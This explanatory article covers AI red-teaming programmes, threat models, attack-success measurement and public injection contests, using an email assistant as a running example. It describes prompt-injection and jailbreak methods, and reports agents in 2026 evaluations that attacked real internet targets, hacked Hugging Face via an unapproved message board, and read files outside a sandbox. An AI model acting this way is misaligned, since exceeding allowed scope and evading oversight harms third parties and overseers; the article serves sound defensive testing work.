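# Red-teaming and adversarial testing programmes for AI systems: how they are run and how resistance to manipulation is validated

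## What adversarial testing of an AI system is, and what it is for

Adversarial testing is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose, with the owner's permission, to learn how it fails before someone else does. The attackers, who may be people or programs, form a red team, and the practice is commonly called red teaming. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines the term broadly, as methodically probing a system as an adversary would. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, described it as a structured search for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often done with the system's developer. Both definitions leave much open, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that six published exercises differed in purpose, in who did the attacking and with what resources, and in what happened to the findings. They share an interest in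 manipulation resistance, meaning how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone crafts inputs to change it.

### Why an ordinary email can change what a system does

An AI system consists of a model and the written instructions, tools, data sources, filters and permissions that the developer puts around it. For example, an office assistant that can read a user's email and send, forward and file messages might be built on a large language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the surrounding software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the bodies of the emails into one text and passes it to the model. The model's continuation may be a summary, but it may also contain a line that the software recognises as a command to forward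 a message and carries out.

The weakness arises because instructions and emails reach the model as a single text. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which a value typed into a web form could run as a command, and programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and values strictly apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can lower the odds of a hijack by labelling the emails as data or training the model to give priority to the developers' instructions, but David C doubts that this will ever bring the odds to zero. The harm a hijack can do depends largely on the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can only summarise emails may mislead its user, while one that can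 forward them may send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

Attacks on images work by a different mechanism, which in the simplest case is arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier that multiplies each of the *n* numbers in an image *x* by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score *w*·*x*. An attacker adds a small change *η*, with each element at most *ε* in size, and the score becomes *w*·*x* + *w*·*η*. If the attacker sets each element to +*ε* or −*ε* to match the sign of its weight, all the changes push the score the same way, and it grows by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The change is hard to see when *ε* is small, but its effect on the score can still be large because *n* is large. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds about 150,000 numbers, so a change of 0.007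 in each moves the score by roughly 1,050 times the average weight. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them. They also showed that high accuracy on ordinary images does not imply resistance to attack. A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after they altered the images, using a larger *ε* of 0.25.

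### Jailbreaks, injections and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a change too small to see. The paper warns that, contrary to a common misreading, the definition doesn't require the change to be invisible, though in such images it usually is.

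A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to try jailbreaking eight language models. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* describes one of the challenges, which was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number.

In a direct prompt injection, the user of an application enters text that overrides the developer's instructions. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name after the engineer Riley Goodside had shown that a model told to translate a sentence into French would return a joke phrase instead if the sentence contained contrary instructions. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which the user is also the attacker but overrides the developer's prohibitions rather than the task the developer set.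 A single input can override both.

Indirect prompt injection turns an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds a line of invisible text to a CV, telling the tool to approve it. The candidate never touches the tool, and the recruiter gets the bad result despite having done nothing wrong. Anyone who knows a user's address can try the same attack on an email assistant. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain the work of Microsoft's AI red team, in which a scammer's email makes a summarising assistant show the user a malicious link.

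### From war games to email agents

The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, hired specialists known as tiger teams did much the same for other organisations.

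Adversarial testing developed separately in machine learning, and earlier than people often suppose. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes of wording could get spam past a filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were learning the same thing. They misspelt suspicious words and padded messages with innocent ones, and in 2005 they moved the text into pictures. Filter makers responded with text recognition, which spammers countered with visual noise. Biggio and Roli concluded that designers who wait for each new trick will always be late. They recommended that designers instead simulate attacks, devise countermeasures and repeat the process before the system goes into use, which is still the basic structure of a red-teaming programme.

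The best argument for adversarial testing came from research on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) asked how a network could do so well on new test images and still fail on near-copies of them. It tentatively suggested that the inputs that cause these failures are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies close to virtually every test case. If so, an attacker who searches for these inputs will find failures that random sampling misses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teams for AI generally, and Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year.

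Chatbots brought the practice to public notice. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist messages to more than 50,000 followers. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, gave this oversight as their motive for automating the search for such failures. They used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier, also a trained model, flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. In the same year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers do the search by hand and published 38,961 of their attacks. OpenAI also began using outside testers that year, when it launched its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

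All of this assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can be someone else, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. They named assistants that read and send email as a likely target, and warned that an injected message could copy itself from mailbox to mailbox. EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued in 2025, was of the kind they had predicted. It let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without any action by the user (*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, 2026). In October 2026, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the AI assistant.

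### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places AI red teaming within the wider field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and adds that it lacks a coherent theory. The boundaries between red teaming and neighbouring activities are therefore unclear, but they matter when interpreting a result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which makes models easy to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that it measures only the notions of harm its makers already had. In an earlier evaluation with a static set of tests, Ganguli and colleagues had found that a model became markedly safer when its prompt contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. But when human attackers asked different questions from those in the tests, they found the prompted model about as easy to break as the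 plain one.

In a penetration test, security experts search a computer system for weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues contrast this with red teaming in the security sense, which starts by modelling an adversary and maps vulnerabilities from the adversary's point of view. In practice the two overlap. For example, the Microsoft team found an outdated video-processing component in an AI service that could have let an attacker reach internal resources, and any competent penetration tester might have found it too. CSET also sees confusion between red teaming and stress testing, because much of what AI companies call red teaming consists of trying out prompts, which is more like stress testing software than simulating a break-in.

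An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements. Feffer and colleagues repeat an old warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one tell the testers less about where the weak points are. A red team's report may well be used as evidence in an audit, but a system can meet every written requirement and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody thought to include.

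### Finding failures and measuring resistance

A developer may want to discover unknown failures, and one example is enough to establish a failure. If a single hidden sentence makes the email assistant forward a contract to a stranger, the assistant is open to that kind of hijack, however many correct replies it gives afterwards. A developer may also want to know how often attacks succeed, perhaps to choose between two models or to see whether a repair helped. One example is nearly useless for this. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, output depends partly on chance, so a prompt that has drawn a harmful answer once may do so every time or one time in a thousand. The developer therefore needs a rate, usually some form of attack success rate, with a carefully chosen denominator. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the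 pictures by hand.

A test designed to find failures tends to be bad at measuring how often they occur. Ganguli and colleagues wanted to do both at once. After each turn, their interface showed the crowdworker two candidate replies and asked for the more harmful one, which they estimated doubled the pace at which workers could find vulnerabilities. This helps with discovery but overstates how often the assistant fails in use. If the replies are independent, an assistant that fails in 5% of its replies will show at least one failure in 9.75% of such pairs. Workers also picked their own topics, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks, so an overall failure rate would mostly describe the habits of those 50 people. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had.

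The automated attacks by Perez and colleagues show even more clearly that a chatbot has no failure rate independent of how the questions are chosen. Their first batch of questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After they trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each success, its questions drew offensive replies from the same chatbot more than 40% of the time. But 78% of these questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacking model had found one weakness and kept exploiting it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) generalises this. A success rate estimates an underlying quantity that depends on what counts as success, the distribution of goals and the conditions of attack, and two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities.

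Most programmes need discovery and measurement in turn, and a full cycle on the email assistant might go like this. The developer and the red team first agree on a threat model, which specifies who is attacking, by what means and for what purpose. Here, the attacker might be an outsider who can only send the user mail and wants a confidential document. The testers fill a test mailbox with invented correspondence, including a dummy contract, and open an outside address that the assistant has no reason to write to. An attack succeeds if the contract arrives at that address. For some days the testers try different attacks in message bodies and attachments, in several languages, until one works. They save it with the assistant's exact configuration and a log of its actions. They then fix a set of similar attack messages and run each several times, using a fresh copy of the mailbox each time.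 Suppose the contract gets out in 18 of 200 attempts. The developer responds by preventing the assistant from sending or forwarding mail while it is processing mail from outsiders, as David C recommends. The red team repeats the 200 attempts and checks that the assistant still forwards mail when the user asks it to. Finally, the red team designs new attacks that take the repair into account, because it developed the old ones against the unrepaired system.

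## Setting the scope, the threat model and the rules of a test

Before testing the email assistant, the developer and the red team have to agree on what to attack, which attackers to imitate and what counts as a success. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security foundation OWASP, starts with objectives and scope, then moves to the details of the system and its uses, and then to the likely threats. This order is sensible because teams that begin with their favourite attacks tend to test only what those attacks reach.

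### The system and its entry points

The team starts by listing everything that can affect what the assistant does. This includes the model and its exact version, the developer's instructions, the search function that picks which emails the model reads, the filter that screens them, the tools for sending, forwarding and filing, and the permissions of the account behind those tools. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the scope into four areas: the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and the behaviour of the whole system when running. A team that looked only at the model would miss a filter that checks message bodies but skips attachments.

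Next, the team works out who can write to each part. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes four capabilities an attacker may have:

- Query access lets the attacker submit inputs directly.
- Resource control lets the attacker change documents, web pages or messages that the model will later read.
- Training data control lets the attacker plant examples for the model to learn from.
- Model control lets the attacker alter the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.

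A stranger who emails the user has resource control over a small part of the inbox, while the user has query access. The other two capabilities, control of the model and control of its training data, can also matter for an office assistant, because a developer who builds on someone else's model is trusting that nobody tampered with either.

The team should also write down what it leaves out. For example, *SoK* (2026), a systematisation-of-knowledge paper on jailbreaks, excludes attackers who can see the training data, fine-tune the model (train it further) or write the opening words of its reply. The stated reason is to concentrate on jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing models, but a developer whose customers can fine-tune its model could not safely exclude fine-tuning.

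### The attacker's goals, knowledge and budget

NIST also sorts attackers' goals into four groups: stopping a system from working, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information and getting round the owner's restrictions on its use. With the email assistant, it is mostly users who would try to get round restrictions, while a stranger is more likely to want the contract or a misleading summary. Each pairing of attacker and goal is a separate test. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which proposes a defence for email assistants, covers only one pairing, in which the attacker wants to plant instructions and can only write and send email. This attacker knows the published attack techniques and roughly how the application inserts emails into the model's input, but has no access to the model's parameters or the application's internal design.

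Which attacks are feasible depends heavily on how much of the model the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access. An attacker with full internals, often called white-box access, can read the parameters and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move the output. The arithmetic attack on image classifiers relied on this kind of knowledge. An attacker with output scores sees the probability of each possible next token, and can therefore tell whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker with output only sees the finished text, so a near miss may look the same as a hopeless try.

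A stranger who emails someone else's assistant has even less access, because the reply goes to the user. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, reproduced this in a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. They told contestants how the assistant selected emails, how each defence worked and what counted as success, but withheld the developer's instructions, the exact name of the sending tool and the model's replies. Contestants also learned which stages of the attack each submission had passed, which a stranger generally would not. But a real attacker could subscribe to the same product, practise on a private mailbox and see every reply. A threat model for an email assistant should therefore describe separately what the attacker can see while preparing and what they can see during the attack. It should also state whether the attacker may practise on other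 models. *SoK* allows this even for attackers with output-only access, and NIST notes that attacks developed on open models can work on closed ones.

The attacker's budget may cover attempts, time, computing power or money. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) instead limits the attacker to 600 steps per prompt of GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that breaks the model when added to a request. This attacker can see the model's internals and the defence's detection thresholds, but cannot change the model or the data used to calibrate the defence. A large budget suits testing a claim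 that a defence works, while a fixed one suits comparing defences or estimating the resources an attacker needs.

An attack can take far more queries than its description suggests. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard GCG run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix. Someone with a copy of the model can run these unobserved, but a stranger sending that many emails would probably be noticed. Even a few hundred attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

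### The formal version

Chouldechova and colleagues formalise these choices by defining a threat model as a triple, *M* = (*s*, *𝒟*, *C*), where *s* is a success criterion, *𝒟* is a probability distribution over attack goals, and *C* is a set of conditions. They wrote the definition for jailbreaks, in which each goal is a forbidden request before the attacker disguises it. For an injection, the goal *g* can be something the attacker wants done, and the response *r* can be the record of everything the assistant did.

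The success criterion *s*(*r*; *g*) equals 1 if the record *r* achieves the goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that *g* is to get the contract out. The criterion "the assistant leaks the contract" would be too vague, because it leaves unclear how to score a draft that was saved but not sent, a summary of the terms, a file sent only after the user clicked "approve", or a message that an outgoing filter blocked after the model had issued the command to send it. A workable criterion would set *s* = 1 if any of the contract's confidential terms reach an outside address without the user's request or approval. The unsent draft and the blocked message then count as 0, and the summary counts as 1. Chouldechova and colleagues call *s* an "oracle" because it stands for the correct verdict, which testers can usually only approximate with a human or automated judge.

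The distribution *𝒟* gives each goal a weight. If *p*(*g*) is the probability that one attempt at goal *g* succeeds under conditions *C*, the quantity that the test is meant to estimate is

α = Σ *𝒟*(*g*) · *p*(*g*),

with the sum running over all the goals. Suppose attempts to steal the contract succeed 9% of the time and attempts to plant a false statement in a summary succeed 40% of the time. If 80% of the weight is on theft, α is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 40% = 15.2%. If the weights are the other way round, α is 33.8%, although nothing about the assistant has changed. A developer might base the weights on how often each kind of attack occurs or on how much damage it would do, and these can give quite different answers. It may be better to publish the rate for each goal as well as the average.

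The conditions *C* cover the rest, and for the email assistant they might be as follows. The attacker can send the user up to three emails per attempt and has no other access. The attacker knows the product and has practised on a private account, but has not seen the developer's instructions or this user's mail. The user always asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The assistant is the released version with all filters on, and the attacker makes one attempt at each goal. A test that allows several attempts and requires only one success estimates a different and usually larger probability.

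A precise definition of failure can still be a poor measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as a failure. A less obvious case is a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote to match the usage policies of large AI companies. They reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for the prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. Some of the reported successes may therefore have been answers that the policy allowed.

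### Generous assumptions and upper bounds

Organisers often give testers more help than a real attacker would have. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed contestants the whole conversation in which their text would appear and told them the exact action they had to make the agent take. A real attacker would have to find out separately, for instance, which email in the inbox to target.

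This generosity is useful because giving the attacker more never makes the best possible attack less likely to succeed. Let *V*(*C*) be the success probability of the best possible attack under conditions *C*, and let *C*′ give the attacker everything in *C* and more. Every attack possible under *C* is also possible under *C*′, so *V*(*C*) ≤ *V*(*C*′). An assistant that withstands the best attacker who has read the whole conversation will do at least as well against one who has to guess what is in it. The developer therefore does not have to work out how much a real attacker could discover, which is hard to know and may change after release.

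But the inequality is about the best attack, and a test measures only the attacks that somebody tried. If the testers are unskilled or short of time, their result may fall below both *V*(*C*) and *V*(*C*′), and then it is not a useful upper bound. Test conditions also tend to be generous in some respects and strict in others. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound only on "single-turn agent vulnerability", because neither attacker nor agent got a second turn. A real attacker might send another email after seeing what the first one did. In 34 of their 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also met set criteria, which always included hiding the hijack from the user. A thief who needs only one contract may not mind if the user finds out an hour later, but under that rule the theft would count as a failed attack.

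### The bare model and the deployed system

The conditions also have to specify whether the target is the model alone or the whole system. The results can be very different, because the surrounding software may stop an attack that succeeded against the model. In LLMail-Inject, about 29,000 distinct messages got the model to call the sending tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. If only the model's tool calls had been measured, all 29,000 would have counted as successes.

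The surrounding software can also increase the risk, since it carries out a hijacked model's commands, and every new tool or data source may give attackers another way in. Abdelnabi and colleagues varied how the attacker's email reached the assistant. At their two easier levels the assistant always read the email, while at the two harder ones the email first had to rank among the ten most relevant to the user's question. This ranking step gives some protection that a test of the model alone would not reveal, though an attacker who can guess what users ask about may be able to write an email that ranks highly.

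The same model can be more vulnerable in one deployment than in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. In the graphical interface, the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1% even with safeguards on. The Decoder reported that attackers had no success against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These two tests used different scenarios, so the software may not explain the whole gap. A buyer of the email assistant should want the figure for that assistant, with its own tools and filters. Its developer has reason to test the bare model too, because a weakness hidden by a filter will return if someone removes or bypasses the filter.

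### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement govern the real testers, as distinct from the imagined attacker described in the threat model. The rules start with authorisation, preferably in a written document that names the systems, accounts, people and dates. The developer can permit attacks on its own assistant, but it cannot permit them on behalf of a separate email provider or the user's correspondents. This is another reason to use the test mailbox and an outside address that the red team controls.

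Invented data avoids most privacy problems. Abdelnabi and colleagues filled their mailbox with synthetic emails and usually asked attackers to make the assistant send a single harmless word to a fixed address. At the hardest level, the secret was a profit forecast from an invented budget. Sending the word proves the attacker controlled the tool just as well as sending someone's medical records would. But an artificial mailbox may be smaller and tidier than a real one, which could affect how often the assistant picks up the attacker's message.

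Harmless substitutes are harder to find when the test is meant to draw out dangerous content, such as help with a weapon. The rules then need to specify who may read the output, where the team stores it and when the team must delete it. Successful attacks need similar care, because other people can reuse them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full collection to government institutes in the UK and the US. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against the open-weight model Qwen but not against any closed model.

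The team also needs to agree in advance when to stop. Sensible triggers include a real person's data appearing, a message going to an address outside the test, and problems affecting the service's ordinary customers. Someone has to watch for these events and have the power to end the test at once. Containment blocks the system from anything outside the agreed scope, which limits the damage if that person is too slow. Containment is especially important for agents, which can act on other people's systems while the testers are looking elsewhere.

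### The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a routine evaluation of how well agents could attack simulated computer networks. Nobody was trying to manipulate the agents. AISI ran seven models on two networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

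The test setup made this behaviour possible. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they provide little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

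The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines. AISI did not detect the activity sooner because it had no monitoring designed to follow this evaluation as it ran.

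AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. Willison (2026) was most surprised that there was no network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled misuse filters, he thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". Both points are fair, because the sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems but did nothing to protect people outside the institute.

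AISI has since begun adding to its simulated networks the detailed network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff must now justify granting internet access. The institute is also introducing live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, along with checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. It notified the affected parties it could identify, including the code-hosting company GitHub, which confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. The model developers' cooperation gave AISI no authority over GitHub or its users.

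Other organisations had similar problems that summer. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluation company Irregular, traces a publicly reported incident to a single scenario in one of the company's test environments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined a case in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, coordinating on an unapproved message board. The sandbox itself may also be vulnerable. Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

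An email assistant is easier to contain than an agent that needs the open internet. The red team can connect it to a mail server that accepts every outgoing message but delivers only to the team's own addresses. The assistant can then behave as it would in use, and the testers can see what it tried to send and to whom. Before the first attack, they should send a message to an outside address through this server and check that it does not arrive.

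## The attackers: experts, public competitions and automated programs

According to *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI uses people, programs and mixtures of the two to carry out attacks, and it hires outside experts for both manual and automated testing. The choice of attackers affects how strong the evidence from a test is. A week without a successful attack on the email assistant is weak evidence of resistance if the attackers were two busy employees, but much stronger evidence if they were fifty specialists with money at stake.

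### Staff, hired experts and bounty hunters

An in-house team usually gets the most help. Its members can read the assistant's instructions, see which filter stopped a message and ask the engineers how the software ranks emails. They can also trace a failure to its cause, which an outsider often cannot. Nasr and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its designers are often in the best position to find the weaknesses. But an in-house team is likely to do worse when the designers' assumptions are wrong. If everyone at the company believes that attachments are harmless, nobody will test them thoroughly. Staff time is also short. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company built an automated attacker of that name partly because exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and yield too few attacks, with too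 little variety, to train a model on.

A developer hires domain experts for knowledge that its staff lack. A chemist can tell whether an answer about a toxic compound would work, where a security engineer might notice only that the model did not refuse. For the email assistant, the expert might be a lawyer who knows which contract terms are worth stealing, or a native speaker of a language that nobody on the team reads. Experts often get access that the public does not. The security company Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But a few experts bring only the techniques they know, and knowing a subject is different from knowing how to attack a model. The top performer on Gray Swan's original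 public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models.

In a bounty programme, outsiders attack the system, often with no more access than a customer has, and the developer pays them for each valid report rather than for their time. Failed attempts cost the developer almost nothing, so a bounty is a cheap way to keep many people looking for flaws. It is a poor measure of resistance, however, because people who give up after an evening seldom report it, and the developer may never learn how many tried and failed.

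The payment rule also affects what contestants work on. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The organisers wanted contestants to keep refining their attacks after the first success, and this rule gave them a reason to, because a rival could take the money with a shorter attack. But contestants who spend time shortening a working attack have less time for challenges that nobody has broken.

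### The 2025 agent challenge

An open competition adds a deadline, a leaderboard and a fixed set of targets. Anyone in the world can enter and adapt their attacks as they go. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of the organisers of Gray Swan's contests, presents this as the advantage over a benchmark.

Gray Swan ran its agent challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a policy for the agent to follow and a violation for the attacker to cause. In one, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Twenty-two models from eight companies, some of them unreleased, served as the agents under false names. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and produced over 62,000 violations, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).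 Every model failed repeatedly, and on every kind of violation tested.

Those totals imply that about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published average is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could presumably hold several attempts. By the same measure, the success rate was 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data. The higher rate is a concern for email assistants, which read outside data, but contestants chose which method to use where, so the two figures do not come from matched trials.

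Gray Swan's contest rules, *Agent Red Teaming*, divided $171,800 in prize money in ways that gave contestants conflicting incentives. The 100 people with the most successful attacks shared $45,000, with speed breaking ties. Another $45,000 was shared equally among successes, so if there were 3,000 in the first two weeks, each would earn $5 from that period's $15,000. Under this rule, a success against the weakest model paid as much as one against the strongest, which gave people a reason to look for easy targets. Two other rules countered this incentive by letting a contestant score only once for each combination of model and violation, and by reserving $25,800 for first successes.

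The organisers introduced OpenAI's o3 model late in the competition and warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because contestants already had working attacks to try.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In late 2025 Dziemian and colleagues ran a second competition on the same platform, this one limited to indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as agents, using office and shopping tools in 18 scenarios, working on software in 15 and operating a graphical interface in 8. The organisers asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the rates are for models with few external safeguards.

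To prevent participants from choosing targets by reputation, the platform gave each model a random false name that differed for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The first model listed was the default, so the default also varied at random. Participants could still discover a weak model by trial and keep attacking it. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, but the number of attempts varied more, with about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 12,000 against Opus 4.5.

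Effort was even more uneven among the contestants, with the 50 most active accounting for about 88% of the activity. The success rates therefore have the same weakness as those from Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers. The ranking of the models is more believable than the rates because it stayed largely stable throughout the contest and had no clear link to the number of people attacking each model.

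Contestants also chose which attempts to submit for judging, after seeing the agent's reply. A program then checked the agent's actions, and a model checked its reply. Contestants submitted only 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of those they made, and the organisers counted the rest as failures. The total number of successes therefore excludes any that contestants overlooked or did not bother to submit.

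Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but contestants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (the other four belonged to a pilot round). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that the contest ended before contestants ran out of attacks.

#### Attacks that travelled and attacks that failed the second time

Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and ran them against every model in the contest and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken the open-weight Qwen model worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with limited time may therefore learn more by attacking the strongest available model first and trying the successful attacks on the others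 than by starting with the weakest.

Many attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. Even for the Claude and GPT models, Dziemian and colleagues could report only that at least half worked a second time. Some of these failures are expected when attacks are collected after a single success. Suppose contestants try 200 different attacks, each of which works 20% of the time. About 40 will succeed, but if the organisers rerun those 40, only about 8 will succeed again, even though the model has not changed. A 20% success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can send emails for free. A developer who wants to use the collection as a test set should run each attack many times, which Dziemian and colleagues found impractical at this scale.

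#### The October 2026 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched the platform on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which was to release new scenarios every week until 2 November. The prize pool was $300,000, seven and a half times that of the previous arena and the largest Gray Swan has offered, according to its *Latest News*.

Part of the reason for the relaunch is that good attackers have become harder to find. When the first contest opened in September 2024, attackers broke the easiest models within minutes and usually broke even the best defended within about a day, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson thinks the pool of people able and willing to do it has shrunk. Gray Swan's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking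 without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. The company now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites the best performers to join paid tests. It also advertises its weekly practice contest, *Proving Ground*, as a way to build a track record that leads to paid work.

Fredrikson also said that every model on the public platform now has guardrails. If these guardrails include the filters that companies switched off for the earlier arena, a lower success rate in the new contest would not show that the models themselves had improved.

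### How an attack program searches

A program can keep trying after people have lost interest. Nasr and colleagues describe most such programs, and human attackers, as repeating four steps. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the most promising and updates the method for producing the next batch. A program attacking the email assistant might write eight emails, send each to a fresh copy of the test mailbox, keep the two that came closest to extracting the contract and write eight more based on the results.

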